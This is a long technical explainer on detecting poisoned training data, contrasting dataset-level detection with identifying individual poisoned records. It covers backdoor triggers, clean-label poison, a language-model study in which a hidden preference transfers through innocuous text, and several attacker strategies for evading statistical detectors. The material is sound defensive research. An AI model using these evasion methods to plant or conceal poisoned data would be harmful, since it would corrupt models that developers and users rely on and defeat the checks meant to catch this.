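# Detecting that training data has been poisoned without finding the poisoned records

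## Poisoned training data and the three questions a detector can answer

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data that a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An image classifier, for instance, learns from a training set, a large collection of records, each a picture with a label. Developers scrape these collections from the web, buy them from vendors or accept them from volunteers. Anyone who can add records to the collection can therefore influence the model without having access to the model itself.

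A hypothetical training set contains 50,000 photographs of road signs, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Of the 5,000 photographs labelled "speed limit", 500 actually show stop signs and have a small yellow square in one corner. A model trained on these photographs classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, because thousands of other stop-sign photographs are labelled correctly. It also learns to associate the yellow square with the speed-limit class, so a yellow sticker on a real stop sign can make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar demonstration from 2017, in which stickers on stop signs made a traffic-sign detector identify them as speed-limit signs.

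This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. The developer usually checks accuracy on clean test pictures, which misses the backdoor because the trigger does not occur in clean test data (*SAGE*, 2026).

### Other kinds of poisoning

The simplest attack changes labels and nothing else. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars in a set of about 9,600 vehicle sounds. The resulting classifier took 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up under 3% of the data, so even a total failure on trucks could cost the classifier less than 3 points of overall accuracy if the other classes held up. The headline rate of 0.5% flatters the attack somewhat, because 48 records were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training data. (The counts are also loose. Dahme's highest rate flips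 192 trucks, out of a training class of about 182.)

Clean-label poison leaves the labels unchanged. The attacker alters a picture slightly so that the model's internal activations for it resemble those for some other picture, but to a person the image still looks correctly labelled. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of picking clean pictures out of a poisoned set. Human inspectors did well when labels had been changed, but hardly better than random choice when the pictures had been altered and the labels were correct.

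Some attackers only want the model to work badly. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a spam filter in which messages labelled as spam contained many words from legitimate email, so the filter gave legitimate email higher spam scores.

Text can also shift a model's attitudes. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained language models on short answers written by another model that was told to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. The trained models picked up the preference even though the researchers had first removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. One of the remaining records, which would look harmless to any reader, pairs a question about what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary."

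### Detection, localisation and identification

Each record i, from 1 to n, has an unseen mark zᵢ, which equals 1 if the record is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A defender can ask three questions about these marks.

- **Detection:** does any zᵢ equal 1? The answer is a single yes or no for the whole dataset.
- **Localisation:** in which part of the dataset do the 1s lie? The answer names a class, a source or a batch, and that part may contain many clean records as well.
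- **Identification:** what is zᵢ for each i? The answer is a verdict on every record.

For the road signs, the correct answers are "yes", "the speed-limit class" and a list of 500 file names. Anyone who has the list can work out the other two answers, but those two aren't enough to work out the list. There can be overwhelming evidence for "yes" and almost no evidence that any particular file is poisoned.

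In much of the literature, "poison detection" means identification. Zeng and colleagues define the term as identifying poisoned samples in a training set, and the Alan Turing Institute's reference page on the technique, *Data Poisoning Detection*, defines it as identifying malicious training data. Goldblum and colleagues use "detection" both for finding corrupted records and for flagging corrupted models. A recent example is *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle refers to detecting poisoned samples. Its method first looks for classes whose records share an unusual shift in the model's activations, which is localisation, and then flags individual records inside those classes, which is identification. *SCR* reports its success rates per record.

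The term "dataset-level" can also mislead. Draganov and colleagues apply it to filters that look across many records to decide which ones to remove. So a claim of 99% detection means little unless it is clear what the 99% is a percentage of. Here, "detection" always refers to the yes-or-no question of whether the data has been poisoned, and a "global test" is any procedure that returns one verdict for a whole dataset, class or source.

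### The mixture model

A simple statistical model puts the three questions on a common footing. Clean records come from a distribution P0 and poisoned records from a distribution Pb, where a record includes its label. Pichler and colleagues assume that each record of a poisoned dataset comes independently from Pb with probability γ and from P0 with probability 1 − γ. Every record then follows the mixture

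P1 = (1 − γ)P0 + γPb.

The poison fraction γ is 500/50,000, or 0.01, for the road signs. Detection means choosing between two hypotheses about the whole dataset, that all n records came from P0 or that all n came from P1. Identification means recovering, for each of the n records, the random draw that decided whether it came from Pb. If Pb equals P0, no test can work, but such "poison" also could not change what the model learns.

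Real attacks differ from this model in ways that sometimes matter. An attacker usually places a fixed number of records. *SAGE* describes an attacker who replaces m of n records and a defender who knows neither m nor which records were replaced. The difference is slight when many records are poisoned. Independent draws at γ = 0.01 would give the road-sign set 500 poisoned pictures on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. The difference is large when very few are poisoned, since independent draws with an expected count of one leave the dataset entirely clean about 37% of the time. The model also scatters poison at random through the set, whereas one contributor's poison may arrive in a single upload. A defender can use that grouping by searching batch by batch, but the model leaves it out.

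### Error rates for records and for datasets

The same words describe the errors of identification and of detection, but they count different things.

| Measure | Records | Datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | Share of clean records that the method flags | Share of clean datasets that set off an alarm |
| True positive rate | Share of poisoned records that the method flags | Share of poisoned datasets that set off an alarm |
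| Precision | Share of flagged records that are poisoned | Share of alarms that come from poisoned datasets |

Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when poison is present, so it is the dataset-level version of the true positive rate. A test's power depends on γ, n and how far Pb is from P0.

Precision depends on how common poison is, which the other two record-level rates do not show. By Bayes' rule,

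precision = γ × TPR / (γ × TPR + (1 − γ) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Yang and colleagues report a true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2%, averaged over attacks, on each of three image datasets. Put those two limits into the road-sign example. The method flags about 498 of the 500 patched pictures, and with them 990 of the 49,500 clean ones, so two flagged pictures in three are clean. At a poison fraction of 5% the same rates give a precision of about 72%. Whether this is good enough depends on what the defender does next. Throwing away 990 good pictures out of 50,000 costs little, but accusing 990 contributors of sabotage would be another matter.

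A filter that judges records one at a time with a 2% false positive rate will flag about 1,000 pictures in a clean set of 50,000, so the presence of flagged records is not evidence of poisoning. To use the filter as a detector, the defender would have to compare the total number of flags in the dataset with the number a clean dataset normally produces.

(Precision can also run the other way. Zeng and colleagues, whose aim is to extract a trustworthy subset, mean by it the share of records marked clean that really are clean.)

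Error rates for whole datasets are much harder to measure than error rates for records. A clean training set provides tens of thousands of records for measuring how often a detector wrongly flags a record, but only one dataset for measuring how often it raises a false alarm. Estimating a false alarm rate of 5% with any confidence takes hundreds of clean datasets, and often a trained model for each. Researchers have mostly not done this work. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all backdoor defences report results only on backdoored models, and give no false positive rate for clean ones. They score a detector by averaging its probability of missing an attack and its probability of raising a false alarm, so a coin toss scores one half. The missing false positive rates matter most if poisoning is rare. Suppose one dataset in a hundred is poisoned and a test has 90% power with a 5% false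 positive rate. Then only about 15% of its alarms come from poisoned datasets.

### Checksums

Engineers can detect altered files without statistics by using a cryptographic hash function. Such a function, for example the widely used SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same string. A defender who hashes a dataset today and again next year can tell whether it changed in between.

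A single hash doesn't show where the change is, but a hash tree, or Merkle tree, does. To build one for 1,024 records, the defender hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get 512 new hashes, then 256, and so on until a single root hash remains after ten rounds. If the root of a tree computed later differs from the stored one, the defender compares the two trees' hashes just below the root, follows the branch that differs, and repeats, reaching the one changed record in ten steps. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses the same structure to prove that a given document belongs to a dataset. For 1,024 documents, the proof takes the document's own hash and ten others.

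The search needs the old tree as well as the old root, so the defender has to keep 2,047 hashes instead of the one needed for detection. A separate hash for every block of a file locates changes exactly, but the storage grows in proportion to the file. *Corruption-Localizing Hashing* (Di Crescenzo, Jiang and Safavi-Naini, 2009) gives up some of that precision to save storage, by hashing a smaller number of overlapping groups of blocks. Whoever checks the file later rules out every block in a group whose hash still matches. The remaining blocks include all the changed ones, and may include some unchanged ones. Both this paper and *A Group Testing Approach to Improved Corruption Localizing Hashing* (De Bonis and Di Crescenzo, 2011) grade a scheme by its localisation factor, roughly the size of the suspect area divided by the size of the real damage. The measure also applies to poisoning. If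 500 pictures are poisoned and the defender can only narrow them down to the 5,000 in the speed-limit class, the localisation factor is 10.

A defender who stores a hash of each file can therefore identify which files have changed, as well as detect that some have. But a hash shows only that a file has changed, and harmless files change too. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. A page can change hands after the maintainer indexes it and before a developer downloads it, so the new owner can replace the image. They proposed that maintainers publish a SHA-256 hash of every image, and six datasets now do so. Checking these hashes completely prevents the substitution, but it also rejects many harmless images. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online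 in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The rest had changed, which can happen when an image is merely re-encoded or resized. Carlini and colleagues had searched the same dataset for signs of a real attack and found none, so as a test for poison the hash would have had a false positive rate of around 62%. Hashes that tolerate small changes reject far fewer harmless images, but an attacker can craft an image to match one.

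The more serious limit is that a hash shows only that data hasn't changed since someone first hashed it. If the 500 patched stop signs were already in the set by then, every later check will pass. Carlini and colleagues show how this can happen with Wikipedia, which developers download as periodic snapshots. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later, and checking the snapshot against its hash would not reveal the edit.

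Dahme overstates the value of cryptographic commitments in calling them the only reliable defence against label flipping. They detect any change made to the labels after the commitment, but Dahme's own list of attackers includes a compromised annotation vendor, who can flip the labels before signing them. The pro-British answers have no earlier clean version to compare with, because the preference was already in the text when the model wrote it.

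A defender in this position has to judge the data by its content. Many methods for doing so still need a clean reference, meaning data or a distribution known to be free of poison, to compare with the suspect set. A flawed reference can be as useless as a hash taken too late. Zeng and colleagues tested a method that caught 99.95% of poisoned pictures when it had 100 clean ones as a reference. When one of those 100 was poisoned, the method caught only 3.11%.

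## Why contamination can be proved when no record can be singled out

Suppose a defender has a sound clean reference and uses it to score every record. For an image, the score might measure how far its representation (the vector of a model's internal activations for it) lies from the average of its class. The defender scales the scores so that clean records have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that clean scores are normally distributed, and that poison raises the scores of k of the n records by δ and leaves the rest unchanged.

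If δ is small, a single score is poor evidence of poisoning, because many clean records score above δ by chance. Across a large dataset, these chance variations mostly cancel out, while the shifts caused by poisoning add up because they all go in the same direction.

### Many weak signals

The sum of n independent clean scores has mean 0 and standard deviation √n, and poison adds kδ to it. The average score therefore moves by

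kδ/√n

standard errors, where a standard error is the amount by which the average typically varies from one clean dataset of this size to another.

If 5% of 50,000 pictures, or 2,500, are poisoned with δ = 0.5, the average moves by 2,500 × 0.5/√50,000, or 5.6 standard errors. An alarm that goes off when the average exceeds 1.645 standard errors has a false positive rate of 5% and would miss this poison in fewer than one dataset in ten thousand.

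A record filter with the same 5% false positive rate flags every picture that scores above 1.645. It catches about 315 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures and flags about 2,375 clean ones, so only 12% of the flagged pictures are poisoned, against 5% of the whole set. A stricter cut does not rescue the filter. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a record with score x is poisoned are

γ/(1 − γ) × exp(δx − δ²/2),

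where γ is the poison fraction. With these numbers, a picture would need a score above 6.1 before it was more likely to be poisoned than clean. The highest score in a set of this size is usually a little over 4, and even that picture has only about a 27% chance of being poisoned.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes poisoning easier to detect but doesn't help identify the poisoned records. With 200,000 pictures, still 5% poisoned, the average moves by 11.2 standard errors, but the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned stays at 12%.

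Detection also needs far less information than identification. It takes one bit to specify whether the data is poisoned, but about 14,300 bits to specify which of the 50,000 pictures are. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel shows that the scores carry at most about 430 bits about which ones they are, and no filter working from the same scores could recover the rest.

The filter's output is still useful if the defender only counts the flags. A clean set would produce about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 49, and the poisoned set produces about 2,690. That is a surplus of 3.9 standard deviations, from a list on which seven pictures in eight are clean. (The count is less sensitive than the average because it ignores how far each score lies from the cut.)

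### A few strong signals

Averaging works badly when poisoned records are rare, even when they are blatant. With 250 poisoned records among ten million and δ = 8, the average moves by 250 × 8/√10,000,000, or about 0.6 standard errors. A test with a 5% false positive rate would flag only about 16% of such datasets.

Yet anyone who sorted the records by score would find the poisoned ones. The highest of ten million clean scores is expected to be about 5.2, while the poisoned scores centre on 8. A filter that flags every record scoring above 5.2 misses, on average, fewer than one of the 250 poisoned records and flags about one clean record.

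So a normal average isn't evidence that a dataset is clean. In this example, the poisoned records can be identified, and the poison can also be detected by counting high scores. About 250 records score above 5.2, where a clean dataset would have about one. The defender missed this by checking only the average, which was the wrong test.

If the number of poisoned records stays fixed, adding clean data makes the average less useful for detecting poisoning. Increasing the total number of records a hundredfold reduces kδ/√n to a tenth of its value. This matters if attacks on language models need roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the training set's size, as some experiments suggest.

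### The rare-and-weak model

The difficult cases lie between these two, where poison is too rare to move the average and too weak for its records to stand out. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, studied this range in general terms. They had other uses in mind, such as spotting a bioweapons attack from slightly raised rates of a symptom in a few places, but their mathematics applies to any collection of scores. In terms of poisoning, their model sets

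poison fraction = n^(−β) and shift δ = √(2r log n),

with natural logarithms. A larger β makes the poison rarer and a larger r makes it stronger. Among a million records, β = 0.5 means 1,000 poisoned ones, β = 0.75 means 32 and β = 0.9 means 4.

The shift has this odd form because the highest of n clean scores grows roughly as √(2 log n). At r = 1, a typical poisoned record is therefore about level with the highest clean one. (The approximation is crude at ordinary sizes. For a million records it gives 5.3, and the true figure is about 4.8.)

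Donoho and Jin concentrate on β between 1/2 and 1 and r below 1. The number of poisoned records, n^(1−β), is then smaller than √n, so the shift they cause in the average, measured in standard errors, shrinks towards zero as n grows. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, note that most tests based on empirical moments, such as the mean and variance, have no power in this range.

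### Higher criticism

The statistic that does work here is higher criticism, which the statistician John Tukey introduced in class notes from 1976. He described a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism tests the whole collection. It takes the share of significant results, subtracts the 5% expected by chance and measures the difference in standard deviations. The psychologist gets about −0.4, while a value of 2 or more would suggest that the collection contains some real effects. The surplus of 3.9 flags in the 50,000 pictures is calculated the same way.

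There is nothing special about 5%, and for rare poison it is a poor choice, because the thousands of clean records above so low a cut swamp the poisoned ones. Donoho and Jin therefore try every level and keep the most striking result:

1. Turn each score into a p-value, the probability that a clean record would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍ₙ₎.
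3. For each rank i, compute √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎)/√(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)). In clean data a share of about p₍ᵢ₎ of the records would have p-values this small. The actual share is i/n, and the formula gives the surplus in standard deviations.
4. Take the largest of these values over the smaller half of the p-values. This is the higher criticism statistic.
5. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a critical value, which the defender chooses to give an acceptable false positive rate.

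Trying many levels creates more opportunities for a false positive, so the critical value has to be higher than for a single level. It also has to come from simulation, because the theoretical approximation fits the original statistic poorly. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated 100,000 clean datasets at each of several sizes. For 125,000 records, the critical value was 4.75 for a false positive rate of 5%, 9.92 for 1% and 31.5 for 0.1%. Most of this inflation comes from the smallest p-value, which is sometimes tiny by chance and makes the statistic very large. They recommend omitting p-values below 1/n from step 4, which lowers the three critical values to 3.30, 3.99 and 4.98. The omitted records still count towards the ranks of the others, so the 250 blatant records in the ten-million example would still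 trigger detection.

The 2015 review also reports simulations of datasets of a million scores, some clean and some with one score in every thousand shifted up by 2. Over 100 repetitions, the higher criticism values of the two kinds were well separated. The separation comes from extra high scores. A clean dataset has about 32 scores above 4, and the 1,000 shifted scores add about 23 more, a surplus of four standard deviations. A list of every score above 4 would be more than half clean and would miss about 977 of the 1,000 shifted scores.

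### The detection boundary

A cut of 4 in that simulation is twice the shift, which looks like the wrong place to search for records centred on 2. Donoho and Jin explain why it isn't. Put the cut at √(2q log n), above the typical poisoned score. If slowly growing factors are ignored, the number of clean records above the cut is n^(1−q), so by chance it varies by about n^((1−q)/2). The number of poisoned records above it is n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). Dividing the second number by the chance variation gives a surplus of

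n^((1+q)/2 − β − (√q−√r)²)

standard deviations. Detection works if some choice of q makes the exponent positive.

When r is below 1/4, the best choice is q = 4r, which puts the cut at twice the shift. Few poisoned records lie above that cut, but an even smaller share of the clean ones do. The exponent becomes r − (β − 1/2). When r is 1/4 or more, twice the shift lies at or beyond the point where clean records run out, and raising the cut past that point gains nothing. The best choice is then q = 1, and the exponent is (1 − β) − (1 − √r)².

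Setting each exponent to zero gives the two parts of the detection boundary, the smallest r at which detection is possible:

- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, the best possible test has a false positive rate and a probability of missing poison that both go to zero as n grows. Below it, their sum goes to 1 for every test, the same as for a coin toss. Yuri Ingster proved this first, for an optimal test that needs the values of β and r in advance. Donoho and Jin then showed that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the same boundary without needing either value.

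In a dataset of a million records with β = 0.75 and r = 0.5, about 32 records are poisoned and their scores are shifted by 3.7. The detection boundary at β = 0.75 is r = 0.25, so detection should be possible, though not from the average score, which moves by only 0.12 standard errors. About 3.4 clean records are expected to score above 4.5, and poisoning adds about 7, for a total of around ten. An alarm triggered by eight or more scores above 4.5 would have a false positive rate of about 2% and a power of about 80%.

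Those ten records are a poor list of the poisoned ones, because a third of them are clean and the other 25 poisoned records are below the cut. Raising the cut to 5 leaves about three poisoned records and usually no clean ones, so a few poisoned records can be identified here with some confidence. But removing them would still leave about 29 of the 32 in the training set.

### How much more identification needs

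Statisticians usually add two error rates when they work out how strong the signal must be to produce a good list of poisoned records. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged records that are clean. The false non-discovery rate is the expected share of poisoned records that the method misses. An empty list scores 0 + 1 = 1, so a useful method must score below 1. In the worked case, the cut at 4.5 scores about 0.33 + 0.78 = 1.11, which is worse than flagging nothing.

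*Optimal Rates and Tradeoffs in Multiple Testing* (Rabinovich, Ramdas and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier result by Arias-Castro and Chen that puts the boundary for this task at r = β. If r is below β, the sum goes to 1 for every procedure as n grows, so in the limit no procedure does better than flagging no records. If r is above β, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure brings the sum down to zero. That procedure takes a tolerated false discovery rate such as 5%, finds the largest i for which p₍ᵢ₎ is at most 0.05 × i/n, and flags the i records with the smallest p-values.

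Abraham, Castillo and Roquain (2021), in *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences*, prove that close to the boundary, the false non-discovery rate, which measures missed records, makes up most of the summed error for most optimal procedures. A defender in this position can produce a list that includes fairly few clean records, but it will still miss some of the poisoned ones.

A perfect list, which contains every poisoned record and no clean ones, needs a still larger shift. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) places that boundary at r = (1 + √(1 − β))² for normal scores. At β = 3/4, the boundaries are r = 0.25 for detection, 0.75 for a nearly complete list and 2.25 for a perfect list. Because the shift is proportional to the square root of r, the nearly complete list needs a shift 1.7 times as large as detection does, and the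 perfect list needs one three times as large.

Gao and Stoev point out that repeated measurements could close this gap. Averaging three independent measurements of every item would make a barely detectable signal strong enough to produce a nearly complete list, and averaging nine would produce a perfect one. Independent measurements are hard to get for poisoned data, because computing the same score again returns the same number, and a second model trained on similar data will probably flag the same clean pictures as unusual.

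One more boundary bears most directly on whether anyone can name even a single record. Donoho and Jin (2004) found that using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure purely as a detector, raising an alarm whenever it flags anything, works only when r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))². The same is true of a test that looks only at the highest score. This threshold equals the detection boundary for β above 3/4 and is higher than it for β between 1/2 and 3/4.

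Bayes' rule leads to the same curve. At a score of √(2q log n), the odds that a record is poisoned are about n^(2√(qr) − r − β). Below the curve, these odds stay under one at every score that any record in the dataset is likely to reach. So when r is between β − 1/2 and (1 − √(1 − β))², a defender with enough data can be practically certain that the dataset contains poison, even though each individual record is more likely to be clean than poisoned.

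For a million records, the four boundaries correspond to these shifts, in standard deviations:

| Poisoned records | β | Detect poison | Name any record | Name nearly all | Name all exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 251 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The figures are limits for very large n, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, the range where nobody can identify any poisoned record is narrow in this model, while the range where a defender can identify only a few is wide.

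The strip is much wider when poison is common, with β below 1/2. The 2,500 weakly poisoned pictures fall in this range, with β at about 0.28. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) gives the boundary for this range, where the shift can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. If the shift is n^(s−1/2), detection is possible when s exceeds β, which is equivalent to kδ/√n growing with n. No poisoned record can be singled out when the shift shrinks towards zero.

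### Why a reliable list implies detection

A correct list of poisoned records also shows whether the dataset is poisoned, so Rabinovich and colleagues rank identifying the records as the harder problem. Real methods make errors, so a list from one of them establishes that the dataset is poisoned only if the method controls its errors over the whole dataset.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can serve as an alarm for poisoned data. In a clean dataset every flag is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate is the probability that the procedure flags anything. If the defender keeps this rate at 5% or below and treats any flag as an alarm, the alarm's false positive rate is also at most 5%. Its power is the probability that the procedure flags at least one record when the dataset is poisoned.

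Detecting contamination does not identify the poisoned records. The average and the higher criticism statistic depend only on the collection of scores, not on which record has which score, so an alarm from either is consistent with a vast number of different sets of poisoned records. The individual scores can narrow these down, but they hardly do in the example of 50,000 pictures. There, the average would almost certainly raise an alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would flag no records more than nine times in ten.

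If a careful method flags no records, that therefore means only that no record stands out. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review makes a similar point about signals that are both rare and weak. For such signals, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate but makes very few discoveries, and testing whether any signal exists is the more reasonable goal.

### Assumptions that fail and assumptions an attacker can break

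The theory assumes a large n, independent records, a known clean distribution and a score that responds to the poison.

Detection can be possible in theory but require a very large dataset, as it does at β = 0.5 and r = 0.05. For poison of this kind, Donoho and Jin (2004) calculated that the expected surplus at the best cut is 1.6 standard deviations for a million records and only 2.3 for ten billion. The critical value for ten billion records is about 2.5, so the test would usually miss the poison even in a dataset of that size. Doubling r to 0.1 raises the surplus to 2.8 for a million records and 6.1 for ten billion. An attacker rarely controls the size of the dataset but does control how many records to poison and how strongly, and can aim for the range where detection is possible in theory but would need more records than any dataset will have.

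Records often aren't independent even when there is no attacker. Photographs come in bursts from the same camera, and web pages contain text copied from other pages. Suppose every pair of clean scores has a correlation of just 0.001. The standard error of the average over 50,000 pictures then grows about sevenfold, and the 5.6 standard errors in the first example fall to 0.8. A contributor can create such correlation on purpose by supplying thousands of similar, harmless records. The 2015 review cites work by Hall and Jin in which higher criticism performed poorly under strong correlation, although they also found a way to use correlation to improve detection when its pattern is known.

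Looking for individually extreme records is more robust to dependence between records. Gao and Stoev prove that above their boundary, a simple threshold finds the exact list under any form of dependence, if it is high enough that even one false flag in the whole dataset is unlikely. Extreme records are therefore the most reliable evidence in a messy dataset, but a careful attacker avoids leaving them.

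Knowing the clean distribution matters most when poison is common and weak. In the first example, the poison raises the average by 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025 standard deviations. An error of that size in the assumed clean mean could hide the poison entirely or cause a false alarm on a clean dataset. The assumed distribution also mattered when Donoho and Jin's review applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. The p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed normal scores, but about 0.01 when they estimated the chance distribution by shuffling the data. They had already rescaled the scores by their own mean and standard deviation to bring them closer to the normal curve. A defender who did the same with the 50,000 pictures would subtract the shift that reveals the poison.

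A sample of clean records can replace the formula. Huang's version of higher criticism compares the suspect set directly with such a sample and reaches the same boundary for normal scores. However, the proof assumes the sample is at least as large as the suspect set, and few defenders have that much trusted data. With 5,000 clean reference pictures, the 5.6 standard errors shrink to 1.7 because the reference average is also uncertain.

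The attacker has the most influence over the score, and weak, uniform poison is the hardest to detect. So far we have assumed that every poisoned record has the same shift, which no real attack would produce. Cai and Wu find that when the shifts vary, the strongest poisoned records set the limit of detection in the rare-and-weak range, so a few strong ones can expose an otherwise subtle attack. They also quote a formula for poisoned scores whose variance differs from that of clean scores. At β = 0.75, it puts the boundary at r = 0.375 if the poisoned scores have half the variance of clean ones, and at 0.25 if the variances are equal. If the poisoned scores have four times the variance, the boundary drops to zero because the wider spread alone makes the poison detectable.

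An attacker can also leave the poison unchanged and offset its effect on the average score. If another 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures are harmless but have scores half a standard deviation too low, the average returns to zero and no longer gives evidence of poisoning. The surplus of pictures flagged for scoring above 1.645 falls from 3.9 standard deviations to 2.2.

Finally, an attacker who knows which score the defender uses can look for poison that doesn't change it. If the poisoned scores have the same distribution as the clean ones, δ is 0, and kδ/√n stays 0 no matter how many records the defender collects. Effective poison has to differ from clean data in some way, but the difference doesn't have to appear in that score.

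## Whether poisoning can be detected without knowing the attack

A defender can respond to such poison by switching to another score, and the attacker can then switch to other poison. A universal test, one that detects every serious attack without knowing it beforehand, would end this cycle. Pichler and colleagues prove that no such test exists for data as varied as images. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim almost the opposite, that any attack that works can be detected. The two results are compatible, mostly because Esfandiari and colleagues prove less than their title suggests.

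### How much the defender knows

Pichler and colleagues compare four defenders, each of whom knows more than the one before. As in the mixture model, P0 is the distribution of clean records and Pb is the distribution of poisoned records.

| What the defender has | What the task amounts to |
| --- | --- |
| The trained model and some clean records | Inspecting a model for signs of poisoned training data |
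| The training set and some clean records | Deciding whether two samples have the same source |
| The training set and P0 itself | Deciding whether data fits a known distribution |
| The training set, P0 and Pb | Choosing between two known distributions |

Each defender can do whatever the one listed above it can. Someone with the training set can train the model, someone who knows P0 can generate any number of clean records, and someone who also knows Pb can ignore it. So if a defender who knows P0 exactly can't detect an attack, neither can one with a clean reference of any size, or one with only the model.

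### When the defender knows the attack

The total variation distance, TV(P0, Pb), is the largest difference between an event's probability under P0 and its probability under Pb. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record.

A defender who knows both distributions does best by working out how probable the dataset is under each hypothesis and choosing the more probable one. The average error of this test (half the false positive rate plus half the probability of missing poison) is ½ minus half the distance between the distributions of whole clean and whole poisoned datasets. Mixing in a fraction γ of poison moves the distribution of a single record by only γ·TV(P0, Pb), and n independent records can be at most n times as far apart as one. The average error is therefore at least

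½ − (γn/2) · TV(P0, Pb).

For the 50,000 road signs, γn is 500, so this limit rules out an average error of 0.1 only if TV is below 0.8/500, or 0.0016. The TV between pictures with a yellow square in the corner and ordinary ones is much larger, so the limit doesn't prevent detection of a known attack of ordinary size.

The limit is also loose. If γn is 1 and the two distributions don't overlap, the formula gives an error of zero. But about 37% of the supposedly poisoned datasets would then contain no poison by chance, so the true average error is about 18%.

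It mainly shows which attacks a fair definition must exclude. If the attacker can make Pb arbitrarily close to P0, every test fails simply because the two distributions can be nearly identical. Pichler and colleagues therefore consider only attacks with TV(P0, Pb) of at least 1 − β, for a fixed β below 1. (This β is unrelated to the exponent in the rare-and-weak model.) When β is small, the distributions of clean and poisoned records hardly overlap, which should make detection easy.

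### Why no test works against every attack

The negative argument has four premises:

1. Clean records are independent draws from exactly P0, so any departure from P0 counts as poison.
2. Poisoned records may have any distribution whose distance from P0 is at least 1 − β.
3. The defender may know P0 but not Pb, and the test must keep its average error at or below some level α for every pair of distributions that premise 2 allows.
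4. The number of possible records, K, is far larger than the square of the number of records in the dataset.

Suppose all K possible records are equally likely in the clean data. The attacker secretly picks βK of them at random and draws all the poison from this list. The poison includes no records outside the list, so its distance from the clean data is at least 1 − β, as premise 2 requires.

However, the defender doesn't have the list, which is itself a random selection of clean records. Poisoned records therefore look clean, both individually and together, until an entry on the list appears twice. Repeats are the defender's only evidence, and as in the birthday problem, they are rare until n approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. When K is infinite, there are no repeats, and every test has an average error of ½ against some attack of this kind, the same as a coin toss.

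For a finite K, a test can reach an average error of α only if

n ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/2α)).

For example, if records have ten yes/no attributes, there are 1,024 possible records. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the attacker's list has 512 entries. The right-hand side is then −0.80 + √(0.65 + 511 × 1.61), or about 27.9, so the defender needs at least 28 records.

That is a minimum, so 28 records may not be enough. The formula doesn't contain γ, so it gives the same minimum whether the attacker poisons every record or one in a hundred. A test that counts pairs of identical records would need roughly 140 records to detect this attack if all of them were poisoned, and roughly 46,000 if 5% were. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a test covering all the allowed attacks exists once the dataset is large enough, but for these 1,024 possible records, their guarantee requires a dataset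 of about 21 million records, even if every one is poisoned.

The minimum grows with the square root of K, and K grows exponentially with the size of a record. A black-and-white icon of 8 by 8 pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, which raises the minimum from 28 to about 3.9 billion. For the black-and-white version of MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum above 10¹¹⁶, with β at 0.001. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it is above 10³⁶⁹⁷. Even for the Adult dataset, a table of census answers with fewer than 50,000 rows, the minimum is at least a billion.

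The infinite case is an idealisation, because any stored dataset has only finitely many possible records. These finite figures show that the idealisation makes no practical difference for images.

### What "universal" means

Pichler and colleagues call attempts to design a universal test "an exercise in futility". They have ruled out a single test with a guaranteed error rate against every distant attack and for every clean distribution. Their result doesn't imply that some attack defeats every test.

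Their example shows the difference. Points in a plane belong to two classes, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The defender reverses the signs of one class's coordinates so that the two classes coincide, projects all the points onto a chosen direction, and uses a standard test to check whether the projections follow the expected bell curve. The attacker, who knows the direction, flips the label of each poisoned record and moves its point so that the projections still follow that curve.

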